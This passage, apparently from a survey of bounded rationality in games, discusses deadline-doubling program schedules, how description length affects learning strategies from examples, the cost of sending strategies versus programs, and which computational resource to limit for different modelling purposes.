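They use this standard to build one program for many kinds of deadline. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on. Suppose another program on the original machine takes t seconds to answer. Some deadline in the series is at least t seconds but less than 2t, and the runs up to and including that one take less than 4t seconds in total. On a machine four times as fast, the series therefore produces an equally good answer within t seconds.

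With rules A, B and C, this program runs nothing for the 1-second deadline, then runs A, A again and C for the next three deadlines. On the faster machine, it produces A's answer after half a second and C's after 2.75 seconds. Its expected payoff is about 0.55, compared with 0.25 for the best program on the original machine and 0.58 for the best on the faster one. It does slightly worse than a program designed for the actual deadline, but its designer doesn't need to know in advance what kind of deadline it will face.

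### Learning and sending strategies

Description length is a natural quantity to penalize when a player has to learn a strategy from examples. Allowing longer descriptions gives the player more strategies to choose from, so the player needs more evidence to tell good strategies from ones that fit the examples by chance.

Suppose a player considers every rule of at most 100 bits and can check how each would have done in a sample of past games, with payoffs between 0 and 1. A standard probability bound shows that about 15,000 games are enough to find a rule within 0.1 points of the best, with 99% confidence. For rules of up to 1,000 bits, about 140,000 games are enough. A rule's running time does not affect the number of games needed.

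Limiting the description length of rules limits how much a player has to observe to learn one, but the learning can still take too long. There are more than 10^30 rules of at most 100 bits, so a player who tested them one by one would never finish in practice, however much evidence it had. A realistic model of learning therefore also has to limit computation.

Similarly, whether to send a strategy or the program that generates it depends on how much computing time the receiver has. The stored solution to limit hold'em would take about a day to send at a billion bits per second. The program would arrive almost at once, but the receiver would then need 900 core-years to rebuild the strategy.

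*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) combines description length and work in a measure that doesn't rank one above the other. The measure is the length of the shortest additional input that lets an agent reach a required level of performance on a given task within a given budget of work. For the safe with a combination of 40 binary digits, a player who can make only one attempt needs to be given all 40 digits, one with time for 2^20 attempts needs 20, and one with time for 2^30 needs ten, ignoring the work of reading them.

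### Who pays for finding the strategy?

A player may need far more time and memory to find a strategy than to carry it out, so a limit on carrying it out can miss most of the difficulty. Dima and Jamroga's uniform strategies partly meet this objection. Such a strategy gets all its information about the game from its input, so its running time includes any search for good moves in that game. The same is true of Liu's decision rules.

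Someone still has to find the general strategy. Dima and Jamroga require only that a suitable one exists, not that the player can verify that it wins. They also prove that no general method can decide whether a player has a strategy that runs within a given time limit and wins every game in a given family, even when there is only one player.

Russell and Subramanian leave this search to the agent's designer. It is manageable for simple programs like the sequences of rules in the mail sorter. With 40 rules that take 1 to 40 seconds, there are about 10^12 possible sequences in which the rules increase in quality. Their method finds the best one in roughly a million steps by building a table of the best sequence ending with each rule at each time. They do not claim to have found the best chess program for an 8-megabyte computer.

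Ignoring the work of designing a strategy is reasonable for a program that will run many times, but not when a player has to invent the strategy during the game, because the search then takes time and memory that the player also needs for playing.

Time and memory limits should therefore come first when a player has to work out its moves during the game, but not in every model of a bounded agent. The resource to limit depends on what the model is for:

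| Purpose of the model | Scarce resource |
|---|---|
| Predict play against a clock on a known machine | Computing steps before the deadline |
| Show that no efficient method wins a whole family of games | Running time as the games grow |
| Design a small device that plays a long game | Working memory, plus program length if both share the same storage |
| Learn a strategy from past games | Description length for the amount of evidence, and time for the search |
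| Send or store a strategy | Description length, among versions the receiver can run in time |
| Choose a strategy in an unfamiliar game | Time and memory for finding it |
| Predict which rules people will avoid | States to keep track of and moves to watch for |
| Build the best agent for a particular computer | All of that computer's limits together |
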